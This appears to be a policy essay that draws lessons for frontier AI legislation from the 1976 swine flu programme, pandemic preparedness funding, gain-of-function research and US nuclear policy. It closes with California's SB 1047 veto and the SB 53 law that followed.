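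In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) still defended the decision, arguing that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. They conceded that starting vaccination on the evidence from Fort Dix deserves serious debate, and that Ford's prominent role in the announcement made the programme look political. They also wrote that the CDC had played down the comparison with 1918, but Sencer's memo suggests otherwise, since its opening list of facts included the 1918 death toll.

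The government's loss of trust is harder to measure. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* quotes the view that the affair "triggered an enduring public backlash against flu vaccination". Neustadt and Fineberg thought the effect on the general public was small and possibly even positive, because millions of people had heard of flu shots for the first time, but they were writing too early to see lasting effects. They found much more damage among journalists, doctors and officials in Washington, who had regarded the CDC as above suspicion. The programme was not much of an issue in the 1976 election. Experts who are wrong may therefore lose credibility mainly with the people whom legislators consult, which could make the next warning harder to act on.

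### Acting before voters were worried

In 1997 an avian flu virus, H5N1, killed six people in Asia. By late 2007 it had infected more than 330 people and killed over half of them, though it did not spread easily from person to person. Most Americans paid little attention. Infection Control Today's *Poll Reveals Many U.S. Adults are Only Moderately Concerned* (2005) reports that in an August survey, 53 percent were not very or not at all familiar with the virus, yet majorities supported specific steps to prepare for a pandemic. Gallup's *Americans Predict Avian Flu Will Reach the U.S* reports that in a poll from 21 to 23 October 2005, 62 percent thought the virus was likely to strike the country, but only 24 percent worried that they or their family would catch it.

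On 1 November 2005, President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for pandemic influenza. Congress provided $3.8 billion in December and $2.3 billion in June 2006, mainly to expand vaccine production and stockpile vaccines and antiviral drugs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic Influenza* (2007). Constituents did not become much more worried in the meantime. CIDRAP's *Survey* (2006) reports that in January 2006, 15 percent of respondents were very concerned about avian flu and only 2 percent had asked a doctor about antiviral drugs.

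Congress also passed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act. Both chambers approved it by unanimous consent in December 2006, according to *Senate Bills*, an archived legislative summary. This procedure requires no recorded vote, so constituents had no vote by which to judge members, and members could support the act without electoral risk.

The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006 created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority to support the late, expensive stages of vaccine and drug development. In 2020 that office managed much of the federal spending on COVID-19 vaccines. Few of the legislators who supported the act are likely to have gained votes from it 14 years later.

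Congress was ahead of voters in 2005, but it was responding to recent events. In 2004 the country had lost half its supply of injectable seasonal flu vaccine to a production failure. Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005, and H5N1 reached Europe while Congress was working on that year's budget. *Never Forget. Always Prepare* (2026), from the federal preparedness agency ASPR, also traces the 2006 act to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to Katrina. None of these events was a pandemic, but they gave legislators visible failures to point to.

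### After COVID-19

On 3 September 2021 the Biden administration announced a $65.3 billion preparedness plan and asked Congress for at least $15 billion immediately, according to ASCP's *Biden Administration Seeking $65B For Future Pandemic Preparedness* (2021). Seven Democratic senators had already asked for at least $30 billion, NY1 (2021) reported. Officials wrote in the White House's *Biden Administration to Transform Capabilities for Pandemic Preparedness* (2021) that it was "hard to imagine a higher return on national investment."

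They had a good case. The Department of Transportation now values a statistical life at $14.2 million, so the whole plan would pay for itself if it saved about 4,600 American lives. If there were a 10 percent chance of another pandemic that would kill a million Americans, the plan would need to prevent fewer than 5 percent of those deaths to break even, without counting the economic damage it avoided.

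Congress never provided the $65 billion. Supporters hoped to put the first instalment into the Democrats' large domestic spending bill, but that bill stalled in the Senate, and the smaller law that replaced it in 2022 left preparedness out. Later that year Congress did pass the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which made permanent some of the programmes that agencies had set up with emergency money, including the CDC's outbreak forecasting.

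Most people preferred prevention to relief in the surveys by Gilens and colleagues. But by August 2026 hardly anyone told Ipsos that disease was the country's most important problem. Public support for preparedness probably outlasted public attention to it. A legislator who had waited for constituents to demand preparedness money would have waited until the next outbreak, when a new vaccine factory would come too late to help.

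In May 2025 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Pandemic Agreement, after a committee vote of 124 in favour, none against and 11 abstentions. It commits governments to stronger prevention and a fairer distribution of vaccines, but gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccination. Members left the hardest issue, how to share pathogen samples and the products that companies develop from them, to an annex that they had to adopt before countries could sign. The United States did not vote, because President Trump had ordered withdrawal from the WHO in January 2025 and ended American participation in the negotiations. Members of Congress can argue for the agreement, but the Senate cannot consider it as a treaty unless a president submits it.

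### Panic and neglect in the budget

People who work on preparedness often describe a cycle of "panic and neglect", in which governments spend heavily after a scare and then lose interest. The pandemic flu money that Congress gave the Department of Health and Human Services seems to fit this description (in millions of dollars):

| Fiscal year | Regular budget | Emergency bills | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
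| 2004 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 2005 | 99 | 83 | 182 |
| 2006 | 63 | 5,620 | 5,683 |
| 2007 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The total fell by 98 percent in a year, and about 95 percent of the four-year sum came from emergency bills. The fall is a misleading sign of neglect, because the Bush administration had planned to spread its request over three years, and the $2.3 billion that Congress approved in June 2006 matched what the administration wanted for 2007. Factories and stockpiles also need more money at the start than later. The neglect is clearer in what happened in 2007. Congress removed $625 million for pandemic flu from an emergency bill after the administration argued that its next regular budget request already covered the subject. In November Bush vetoed the health budget, which contained $764 million for pandemic flu.

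Emergency bills provide money quickly, but an agency can't easily hire permanent staff or sign long contracts when it can't count on another bill. The regular budget is steadier, but preparedness competes there with popular programmes. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* for 2027 describes a bill with about $210 billion in base discretionary funding, which pays for schools, medical research and job training as well as preparedness.

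The laws have followed a similar pattern. Congress renewed the 2006 act in 2013, after the H1N1 flu pandemic, and in 2019, after the Ebola and Zika outbreaks, each time making changes that reflected the latest emergency. Many provisions then expired in September 2023, a few years after the worst pandemic in a century. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025), the first version of a December 2024 spending bill included a renewal, but Congress removed it before passing the bill.

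"Neglect" is still too strong a word for the whole system. Most of the expired provisions only authorised spending, and Congress continued to fund several of the programmes, including grants to state health departments and hospitals. Each scare also produced an institution that outlasted it. Spending jumps and then falls, but usually not to zero. The Trump administration's 2026 budget proposal would have reversed some of these gains by eliminating some preparedness programmes and moving others. Congress has since passed a health budget for 2026, and on 24 November 2026 Representative Lori Trahan's office announced a new preparedness bill with Representative Neal Dunn, a Republican. The bill can pass only if this Congress acts in its last weeks or the new one takes it up.

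### Research that could start a pandemic

The government heard almost no disagreement from the experts it consulted in 1976, but experts have disagreed openly for more than a decade about research that makes pathogens more dangerous, often called gain-of-function research. In 2011 two laboratories reported that they had altered H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters of this research say it shows which changes in wild viruses to watch for and helps prepare vaccines. Critics say the benefits are small and that an accident could start the pandemic the research is meant to prevent.

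The two sides also estimated the danger very differently. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret experiments, replied that his laboratory's precautions made such an accident unlikely even over billions of years. Both calculations started from records of laboratory infections, but they differed on how closely a modern high-security laboratory resembles the ones in those records and how likely an infected worker would be to pass the virus on. Fouchier knew his laboratory best, but he also had the most to lose from a ban, much like experts who work for AI companies.

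Presidents and their officials have made most of the decisions about gain-of-function research. In October 2014, after several safety lapses at federal laboratories, the Obama administration paused new funding for such studies on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review, but only a handful of projects ever went through it. In 2024, the Biden administration published a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, Trump signed an executive order that stopped federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran. It also paused such research in the United States until officials had written a new policy, but they missed the order's 120-day deadline.

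Congress has done less. The PREVENT Pandemics Act barred the health department from funding work on potential pandemic pathogens in countries of concern. In 2024 a Senate committee approved a bill to create an independent board that would review risky research before agencies could fund it, but the full Senate did not pass it. An independent board would separate the people who judge the risk from those who do or fund the research, though it wouldn't end the scientific dispute. It would also outlast a change of president, whereas policy on this research changed direction three times in eleven years.

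Legislators who do nothing because experts disagree are still taking a risk. If Lipsitch and Inglesby are roughly right, ten laboratories working for ten years would have a 1 to 10 percent chance of starting a pandemic, but if Fouchier is right, a ban would give up useful knowledge with no real gain in safety. A legislator who can't tell which estimate is better can still ask what the research has contributed to a vaccine or to monitoring that safer methods could not have provided. Evidence on that already exists, whereas measuring the accident rate would take many more years of risky work.

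### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI differs from pandemics mainly because there are no past AI catastrophes to count. The world has had a pandemic about every 20 years since 1918, with flu in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and then COVID-19. Legislators can use this base rate to justify steady spending without knowing when the next pandemic will start, but it is much less useful for predicting whether one will start in a particular winter. In 1976 the virologist Edwin Kilbourne noticed that pandemics had come 11 years apart, in 1946, 1957 and 1968, and warned that another was coming. A mild one did arrive in 1977, from a different virus, but the next came 32 years later. The experts of 1976 had about 60 years of records and still read too much into them. People who forecast AI catastrophe have no such records, so legislators have more reason to ask them what evidence would change their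 minds.

Industry also has different interests in the two cases. Pandemic preparedness brings vaccine makers government contracts, which probably helped the 2006 act pass without opposition. The testing bill would impose costs on AI companies, and at least some of them would lobby against it. Voters' lack of interest, which made the 2006 act easier to pass, could make the testing bill easier to block.

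The testing bill would also burden constituents less than the swine flu programme did. In 1976 the government asked healthy people to accept an injection, and some of them became paralysed. If AI tests turn out to be unnecessary, most constituents will only have waited longer for a new product. That mistake would probably damage trust in experts less than the 1976 programme did, although a ban of several years could do much more damage.

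Neustadt and Fineberg's main lesson does apply to AI. Hiring and training people to test frontier models takes time, as growing vaccine in eggs did, so Congress has a reason to start before the danger is certain. It can decide later whether to hold products back. The law could state in advance which test results would delay a release, and require testers to report the cost of delays as well as the dangers they find. In 1976 the CDC discovered the harm from its own vaccine only because it had set up an unusually thorough system to look for side effects.

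## What does nuclear policy show?

For twenty years, Congress had the Atomic Energy Commission both promote nuclear power and regulate it, and few voters paid attention. This was a more awkward double role than the CDC's in 1976, when it ran the swine flu campaign and also monitored its side effects. Congress behaved differently on nuclear weapons. In 1983 the House passed a nonbinding nuclear freeze resolution that millions of voters had asked for. In 1991 senators voted to help secure Soviet warheads, although many constituents wanted the money spent at home.

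### An agency with two jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put American nuclear technology under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which owned the country's reactors and their fuel. Congress oversaw the commission through a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber. The commission had to keep the committee fully informed, but much of the information was secret, so other legislators could do little but accept the committee's recommendations. POWER's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 3*, a chapter from a hostile history of the industry, treats the committee as a major mistake because it blurred the line between legislators and the executive branch.

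In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors under licence, and told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to encourage nuclear power as well as regulate its safety. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*, the AEC tried to protect the public without "imposing excessive requirements that would inhibit the growth of the industry". These aims conflicted even for honest officials, because extra safety requirements raised the price of the reactors they wanted utilities to buy.

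The aims conflicted in 1956, when a group of companies applied to build an experimental reactor near Detroit. The AEC's scientific advisory committee reported that there was not yet enough evidence that the design was safe. The AEC issued the construction permit anyway and resisted publishing the report, which angered Senator Clinton Anderson, the chairman of the Joint Committee. Ten years later, part of the reactor's core melted, though little radiation escaped.

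Utilities were also worried about what an accident would cost them. In March 1957 a government laboratory estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion in property damage, though it stressed that such an accident was extremely unlikely. Insurers would cover only $60 million. The Price-Anderson Act, which Anderson sponsored with Representative Melvin Price, required companies to buy that insurance, added up to $500 million of government money, and barred claims above the total of $560 million. That total was 8 percent of the estimated worst-case property damage. Hardly any of the people who lived near a reactor knew that they carried the rest of the risk.

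The cap had a reasonable defence. Without it, utilities might not have built reactors at all, and a utility that went bankrupt after an accident would probably have paid its victims less than $560 million. Anderson also used the bill, which the companies needed, to make the scientists' safety reports public and to require a hearing on every reactor. Congress meant the cap to be temporary but has renewed it repeatedly, most recently in 2024, when it extended the cap until the end of 2065. Reactor owners now share the cost of a large accident, and the limit is above $16 billion.

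The AEC lost its authority when its critics acquired their own experts. In the mid-1960s it had updated the accident estimate and found that the worst case might kill 45,000 people, but it did not release the result until 1973. Around 1971, small-scale tests cast doubt on the emergency systems meant to cool a reactor after a pipe broke. The AEC held months of public hearings on these systems in 1972 and 1973, and some of its own specialists testified that they were not satisfied with them. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC, giving safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the promotion of nuclear power to another agency. It closed the Joint Committee three years later.

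American reactors did not cause a disaster in those years, so legislators who deferred to the AEC were not obviously wrong about the danger, but deferring was a poor way to find out how serious it was. Culpepper's account of subjects that voters pay little attention to would predict that legislators rely on whoever knows most, and here that was the agency whose success depended on building more reactors. Legislators could have asked for a second opinion at any time after 1956, when the AEC's own scientists showed that one was available.

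### Odds that looked too exact

The AEC commissioned a much more ambitious estimate of the danger before Congress abolished the agency. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the work, and the NRC published the final version, the *Reactor Safety Study*, in October 1975. Its executive summary answered questions an ordinary reader might ask, such as whether a nuclear plant can explode like an atom bomb.

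No large commercial reactor had melted down, so Rasmussen's team listed the ways an accident might unfold, broke each one down into failures of pumps, valves, power supplies and operators, and multiplied the probabilities of those failures. They calculated that a given reactor's core had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of melting each year. The summary also gave 100 reactors the same chance as meteorites of killing 1,000 or more people in a year, one in a million.

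Multiplying failure probabilities works well only if the failures are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pump fails 1 time in 100 when operators need it and that its backup is equally reliable. If nothing connects the two, both fail 1 time in 10,000. But if 5 percent of each pump's failures come from a flood or fire that disables both, both fail about 1 time in 1,700. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, who was using a candle to look for air leaks, set fire to cables that served several safety systems. The study allowed for shared causes like this, but the strength of the links had to be guessed.

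In July 1977 the NRC set up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group praised the study's method. Lewis told The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the group had no reason to think Rasmussen had overstated or understated the risk, but was sure that the team had "greatly understated the uncertainty". In January 1979 the NRC's chairman sent Congress the commission's response (Hendrie 1979). The commission withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary, agreed that the peer review had been inadequate and, according to the campaign group WISE International, said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. The nuclear industry's research institute disagreed. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study's numbers were most likely pessimistic, and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four.

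Ten weeks after Hendrie's letter, about half the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American commercial reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by then. If Rasmussen's central estimate was right, the chance of a meltdown in that time was about 2.5 percent. At the upper end of his range, 1 in 3,000 per reactor-year, it was about 15 percent. The accident therefore counts against the central estimate but doesn't refute it. There have now been roughly 5,000 reactor-years and one meltdown, which is consistent with any rate between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

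The study was more useful for showing that small leaks and human mistakes contributed more to the danger than the huge pipe breaks that regulators concentrated on. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues urged the NRC in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report* to change its priorities accordingly. A stuck valve and operators who misread it caused the accident at Three Mile Island.

Forecasters of an AI catastrophe lack even the failure records that Rasmussen had for pumps, so a legislator who hears that the risk is 2 percent should ask for the range around that figure and who outside the project has checked it. Asking which failures contribute most to the risk would also help, since that part of Rasmussen's findings was sound enough to act on.

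### Soviet warheads and voters at home

After a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, the Soviet Union, which had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons on its territory, began to break up. Senator Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee, met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev and came home worried about who would control the weapons. With Les Aspin, his counterpart in the House, he added $1 billion to a defence bill to feed Soviet citizens and help dismantle the arsenal.

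The timing was bad because the country was coming out of a recession and Harris Wofford had just won a Senate seat in Pennsylvania in an upset by stressing needs at home. President George H. W. Bush's administration would say only that it had no objection to the plan. Nunn and Aspin withdrew it on 13 November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *$1-Billion Soviet Aid Plan Cut From Pentagon’s Bill*, colleagues in both parties told Nunn that the aid was necessary but that their constituents were saying "Take care of our own needs". Those colleagues were acting as delegates against their own stated judgment, which legislators rarely admit so openly.

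The legislators may have misread their constituents, or at least overestimated how broadly they opposed aid. In a Washington Post–ABC News poll that August, 75 percent of Americans opposed cash grants to the Soviet Union, but many supported humanitarian and technical help (Los Angeles Times, *75% in Poll Oppose Giving Soviets Cash*). Dismantling missiles is technical help, but the proposal had combined it with food and economic assistance, and voters who heard "a billion dollars for the Soviets" were likely to think of the part they disliked.

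Twelve days later, on 25 November according to the U.S. Senate's roll-call list, senators voted 86 to 8 to let Bush spend up to $500 million of the defence budget on destroying Soviet weapons. They then voted 87 to 7 to approve up to $200 million more for an airlift of food and medicine. The final law, which Bush signed on 12 December, provided $400 million in its first year to destroy weapons.

Briefings by specialists help explain the reversal. Ashton Carter, a Harvard physicist, had led a study of what might happen to the Soviet arsenal if the state collapsed. He briefed Nunn and the Indiana Republican Richard Lugar, and a few days later a larger group of senators. *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis 2013), a review of the evidence on what charitable foundations contributed, finds that the briefing persuaded several senators who had opposed the earlier plan. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations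 had paid for the research, so Carter's team did not depend on the Pentagon or on a company hoping for a contract.

But much else changed in those twelve days. Nunn gained a Republican partner, the bill shrank, and the leaders of the two parties agreed to stop attacking each other over foreign aid. Soviet officials also came to Washington to ask for help, and one dissertation that Soskis cites attributes the sense of crisis mostly to them. Nunn was convinced before he met Carter. Soskis concludes that a similar law might have passed without the foundations' research, but almost certainly not as quickly. That seems right, and speed mattered because the Soviet Union dissolved a month later.

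Senators also explained themselves. In the Congressional Record's *Senate Debate on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act* (1991), Robert Byrd of West Virginia told the chamber that he had voted against foreign aid for years and probably would again. He wanted no "misunderstanding among my constituents". This money, he said, would protect the United States and allow it to spend less on defence and more on its own roads and people. His speech comes close to what Pitkin asks of a representative who departs from constituents' wishes, because it addresses their objection directly. Bob Dole, the Republican leader, asked that nobody attack Bush for spending money the Senate had just authorised, and the Democrat Al Gore agreed.

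*Nunn-Lugar 25th Anniversary Shows Cooperative Security Worked* (Blanton and Savranskaya, 2016) includes a CIA list of 3,429 strategic warheads outside Russia in 1991, mostly in Ukraine and Kazakhstan. That December, Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary, said that if the Soviets kept control of 99 percent of 25,000 weapons, they would still lose 250. They are not known to have lost any. Blanton and Savranskaya give the Nunn-Lugar programme much of the credit, but Russian officers guarded the weapons throughout, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan chose to give theirs up, so nobody can say how many warheads would have gone missing without American money.

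By May 2013, the Nunn–Lugar programme had deactivated 7,616 warheads, 57 percent of the original total and 82 percent of the target for 2018, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013). It had also destroyed 926 intercontinental missiles, 498 of their silos, 155 bombers and 33 missile submarines.

Russia then decided that it no longer needed the help. Horner and Collina's *Nunn-Lugar Program Scaled Back* describes how the agreement behind the work expired in June 2013 and a narrower one replaced it. Russia took over destroying its own missiles and chemical weapons, partly because it disliked having Americans at its most sensitive sites. At the end of 2014, after the invasion of Crimea, it stopped most of the remaining work, although the United States has continued similar work in other countries.

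Voters seem to have taken little notice either way. *Nuclear Deposturing and U.S. Public Opinion* (Hinote, 1994), a review of polls by an Air Force officer at Harvard for the military command in charge of the weapons, found that officials had considerable "maneuver room" because the public no longer saw nuclear war as a pressing problem. Hinote thought officials would lose support if they contradicted military leaders in public, spent much more money or appeared to trust Russia too far. The billion-dollar plan of 1991 looked like new spending on a foreign government, while the version that passed took one-sixth of 1 percent of the existing defence budget and paid for the destruction of weapons aimed at Americans. Legislators may have more freedom than they think on an issue that gets little public attention, provided they work out which feature of a proposal would offend people.

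### Eleven million votes for a freeze

Few campaigns have drawn more voter attention to a catastrophic risk than the nuclear freeze. In the early 1980s, as Ronald Reagan expanded the American arsenal, activists proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons Freeze Movement* (1982) mentions a Gallup poll in which more than three-quarters of Americans favoured halving both arsenals. On 10 March 1982 supporters introduced freeze resolutions in both chambers of Congress. That August the House voted 204 to 202 to replace the freeze with a milder call for reductions (Voteview, *97th Congress > House > Vote 590*).

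The campaign then took the freeze proposal to voters in nine states and the District of Columbia in November 1982, and according to Ranney (1983) it lost only in Arizona. Roach and Tullos (1983), in *The Freeze Down South*, count more than eleven million votes in favour that autumn and victories in 34 of 37 local referendums.

In Massachusetts the question revived the practice, which Burke had rejected, of constituents instructing their representatives. The ballot question, kept in the City of Somerville's election archive, was whether "the Senator from this district be instructed" to vote for a resolution in favour of a freeze. The instruction was not binding, and the senator sat in the state legislature, which has no power over nuclear weapons, so voters could state a clear aim but had no way to carry it out through this vote.

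The vote total is also weaker evidence of salience than it seems. Ranney found that turnout on the freeze averaged 37.6 percent, compared with 40.2 percent for all the referendums that year. The issue therefore did not draw unusual numbers to the polls, although the difference may partly reflect which states held the votes. Opinion was not entirely settled either. After the election, 39 percent of respondents in a poll for TIME agreed with Reagan that foreign Communists had "duped" the movement's leaders, a charge the magazine called totally unsupported.

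On 4 May 1983 the House voted 278 to 149 for a nuclear freeze resolution that NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* describes as non-binding and largely symbolic. Reagan's supporters had amended it so that a freeze would lapse unless reductions followed within a set time. The amended resolution neither endorsed Reagan's policy nor fully repudiated it, according to Illinois Issues (1983). Reagan said it was not "an answer to arms control that I can responsibly support" (the Press's *N-freeze call fails to thaw Reagan* (1983)). In October the Senate voted down a similar measure.

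Less than three weeks after passing the freeze, the House voted 239 to 186 to release money for the MX, a large new missile. At least 80 of its 435 members must have voted for both. Some probably supported the freeze to please the public, then sided with the Pentagon on the vote that had practical effect. Others, including Aspin and Gore, supported the missile in return for a more flexible American position in the arms talks. That was a serious attempt to turn public pressure into policy, but constituents who had voted for a freeze might understandably not have seen it that way.

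Scholars disagree about what the campaign achieved. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives protest movements in America and Europe much of the credit for pushing Reagan towards arms control. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf, who has studied several periods of protest, also thinks public pressure helped get American governments to negotiate. The timing is consistent with their view. In a radio address in April 1982, five weeks after the freeze resolutions, Reagan told protesters "I'm with you" and said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". His negotiators began strategic arms talks in June. David Meyer, another political scientist, emphasises how the movement lost force as politicians adopted a vaguer version of its demand.

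Sceptics of the freeze campaign's influence have a good case on the treaties. Reagan won 49 states in 1984 against a Democrat who supported the freeze, and the campaign had faded by the time he and Gorbachev signed a treaty in 1987 to eliminate their medium-range missiles. Gorbachev's arrival in 1985 probably explains more of that agreement than American referendums do, and Reagan disliked nuclear weapons more than his critics realised. The freeze campaign probably sped up the opening of talks and made agreement safer for a Republican president, but it did not stop any weapons from being built.

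### Advice, second chances and reasons

| | Reactors, 1946–1974 | Freeze, 1982–1983 | Soviet weapons, 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom did Congress mainly follow? | The AEC | Voters, in a non-binding vote | Nunn, Lugar and outside specialists |
| How independent were the experts? | Barely, since their agency promoted reactors | Mixed, with campaigners on one side and officials on the other | Largely, since foundations paid them |
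| Could Congress reverse the decision? | The rules, yes, but not an accident | Easily | Yes, by ending the funding |
| Did members explain it to constituents? | Seldom, and much was secret | Yes, but the text was ambiguous | Yes, in the Senate debate |

Independence mattered more than expertise. The AEC employed many of the country's best nuclear scientists, but Congress learned too little from them because the agency decided which of their doubts others heard. Carter's group knew less about Soviet bases than the CIA did, but it could brief any senator who would listen. A member considering the AI testing bill would do well to ask who can stop a tester from publishing an awkward result.

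The 1991 decision was also unusually easy to defend under uncertainty. If the danger had turned out to be small, Congress would have wasted $400 million and could have stopped paying the next year. If the danger was large and Congress had done nothing, a warhead might have been stolen, and no later vote could have recovered it. Building reactors was harder to reverse, because each plant would run for decades and its waste would last far longer. Like the Soviet programme, the testing bill would be relatively easy to reverse, but a ban of several years on new AI models would not.

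The 1983 nuclear freeze resolution was the measure most responsive to voters and the least effective. A similar resolution is the most likely mistake on AI. A member could vote for a resolution that calls for safe AI and then vote against safety tests, and most constituents who remembered either vote would remember the resolution.

### Limits and licences in 2026

Much of what these policies built has since lapsed. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026) explain in *(Just Like) New START is Over* that the two countries have no such limit for the first time in decades, though they mention a reported informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. Trump had declined Putin's offer to keep observing the limits while the two sides negotiated.

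In a YouGov poll of 1,000 registered voters that January, however, 91 percent said the United States should negotiate a new agreement to keep or lower the limits. Eighty-five percent of Trump's own voters wanted him to accept the Russian offer, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Americans Across Party Lines Want the U.S. to Keep Nuclear Limits* (2026). Nunn helped to found that organisation, which favours arms control, and the respondents may have heard of the treaty for the first time in the question. Even so, the majorities were very large, and they did not change policy. On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, repeating Reagan's line that a nuclear war cannot be won. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls this useful but "woefully insufficient", and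 no negotiations are under way.

Reactor policy is moving back towards promotion. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act (88 to 2 in the Senate), which required the NRC to rewrite its mission so that regulation does not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power. In May 2025 Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to overhaul its rules. Supporters can fairly say that slow licensing also does harm, including more pollution from coal and gas. The NRC still has no duty to promote nuclear power, but its instructions are now rather similar to the AEC's.

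### Who owned the technology

The comparison with AI is weakest on ownership. In 1946 the US government owned every American reactor and all the material that could fuel one, and it kept ownership of the fuel until 1964, so Congress could decide when and on what terms companies entered the industry. Companies built frontier AI models with private money, and more than a billion people were using AI before Congress had settled on any rules for it. AI companies have not needed a liability limit like the one in the Price-Anderson Act before releasing their products, so Congress has less to bargain with than Anderson had in 1957, unless the companies want something from it.

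AI also differs from nuclear power in who holds the expertise. Much of the government's knowledge of reactors came from its own laboratories, so scientists paid by the government could contradict the AEC in 1956 and again in 1972. A new AI regulator would have to hire its experts away from the companies or train them itself.

AI models are also harder to count than nuclear weapons. Inspectors could watch a crew cut up a bomber, and a warhead taken from a Soviet depot would have been missing from it. A thief who copies an AI model leaves the original in place and can make as many more copies as there are computers to run them. Cheney feared that securing 99 percent of Soviet nuclear weapons would still leave 250 loose. With a dangerous AI model, the theft of one copy could do as much damage as the theft of every copy, and no later programme could buy the copies back.

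## What have legislators done about AI, and whom did they follow?

California and New York have passed laws on the catastrophic risks of frontier AI models. Congress has not, although its members have written several bills that resemble the testing bill. In both states the legislature approved a stronger bill than the governor would accept. The negotiated laws mainly require companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

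### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill also required a yearly outside audit and barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. In May 2024 the state Senate passed an early version 32 to 1, according to the website California Compute. In August, about a quarter of those who voted in each house opposed the final version.

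Rival polls gave opposite results, so a delegate could have cited one to support either vote. That July, the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that 59 percent of Californians supported the bill and 20 percent opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28 percent in support and 46 percent against. The Chamber's question told people that the bill could make small startups pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, although few startups spend $100 million on training a model.

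Experts were divided too. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, opposed it. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. Their employers mostly opposed it, and *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense lobbying campaign by the industry. Eight Californian Democrats in Congress also asked for a veto, partly because they thought the federal government should handle the issue.

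Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He thought the bill could create a "false sense of security" because smaller models might prove just as dangerous, which is a reason to cover more models. But he also complained that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, which is a reason to cover fewer uses. His most general objection was that the bill did not rest on an analysis of how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

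The veto message meets Pitkin's standard fairly well, since the governor explains to constituents why a popular aim did not justify this particular bill. The governor also mentions that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so readers could see what the state stood to lose. Legislators could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but they did not try. The California Legislature has not overridden a governor's veto for more than forty years.

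### What survived in California and New York

Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. Li led it with Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 and had founded a company with money from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had also fought the bill. That does not discredit the group, whose members held a range of views, but a governor makes part of the decision when he chooses the experts.

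The group published a draft in March 2025 and, after public comment, the final version on 17 June, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). In the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani, Singer and colleagues took no position on any bill and summed up their approach as "trust but verify". They wanted companies to disclose more about their testing and safety practices, and outsiders to be able to check what the companies disclosed. They also favoured incident reporting and whistleblower protection. One of their historical examples was the tobacco industry, which knew its product was dangerous long before it admitted this publicly.

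Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, to follow these recommendations, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. Anthropic endorsed it, and the industry fought it less hard than it had fought SB 1047.

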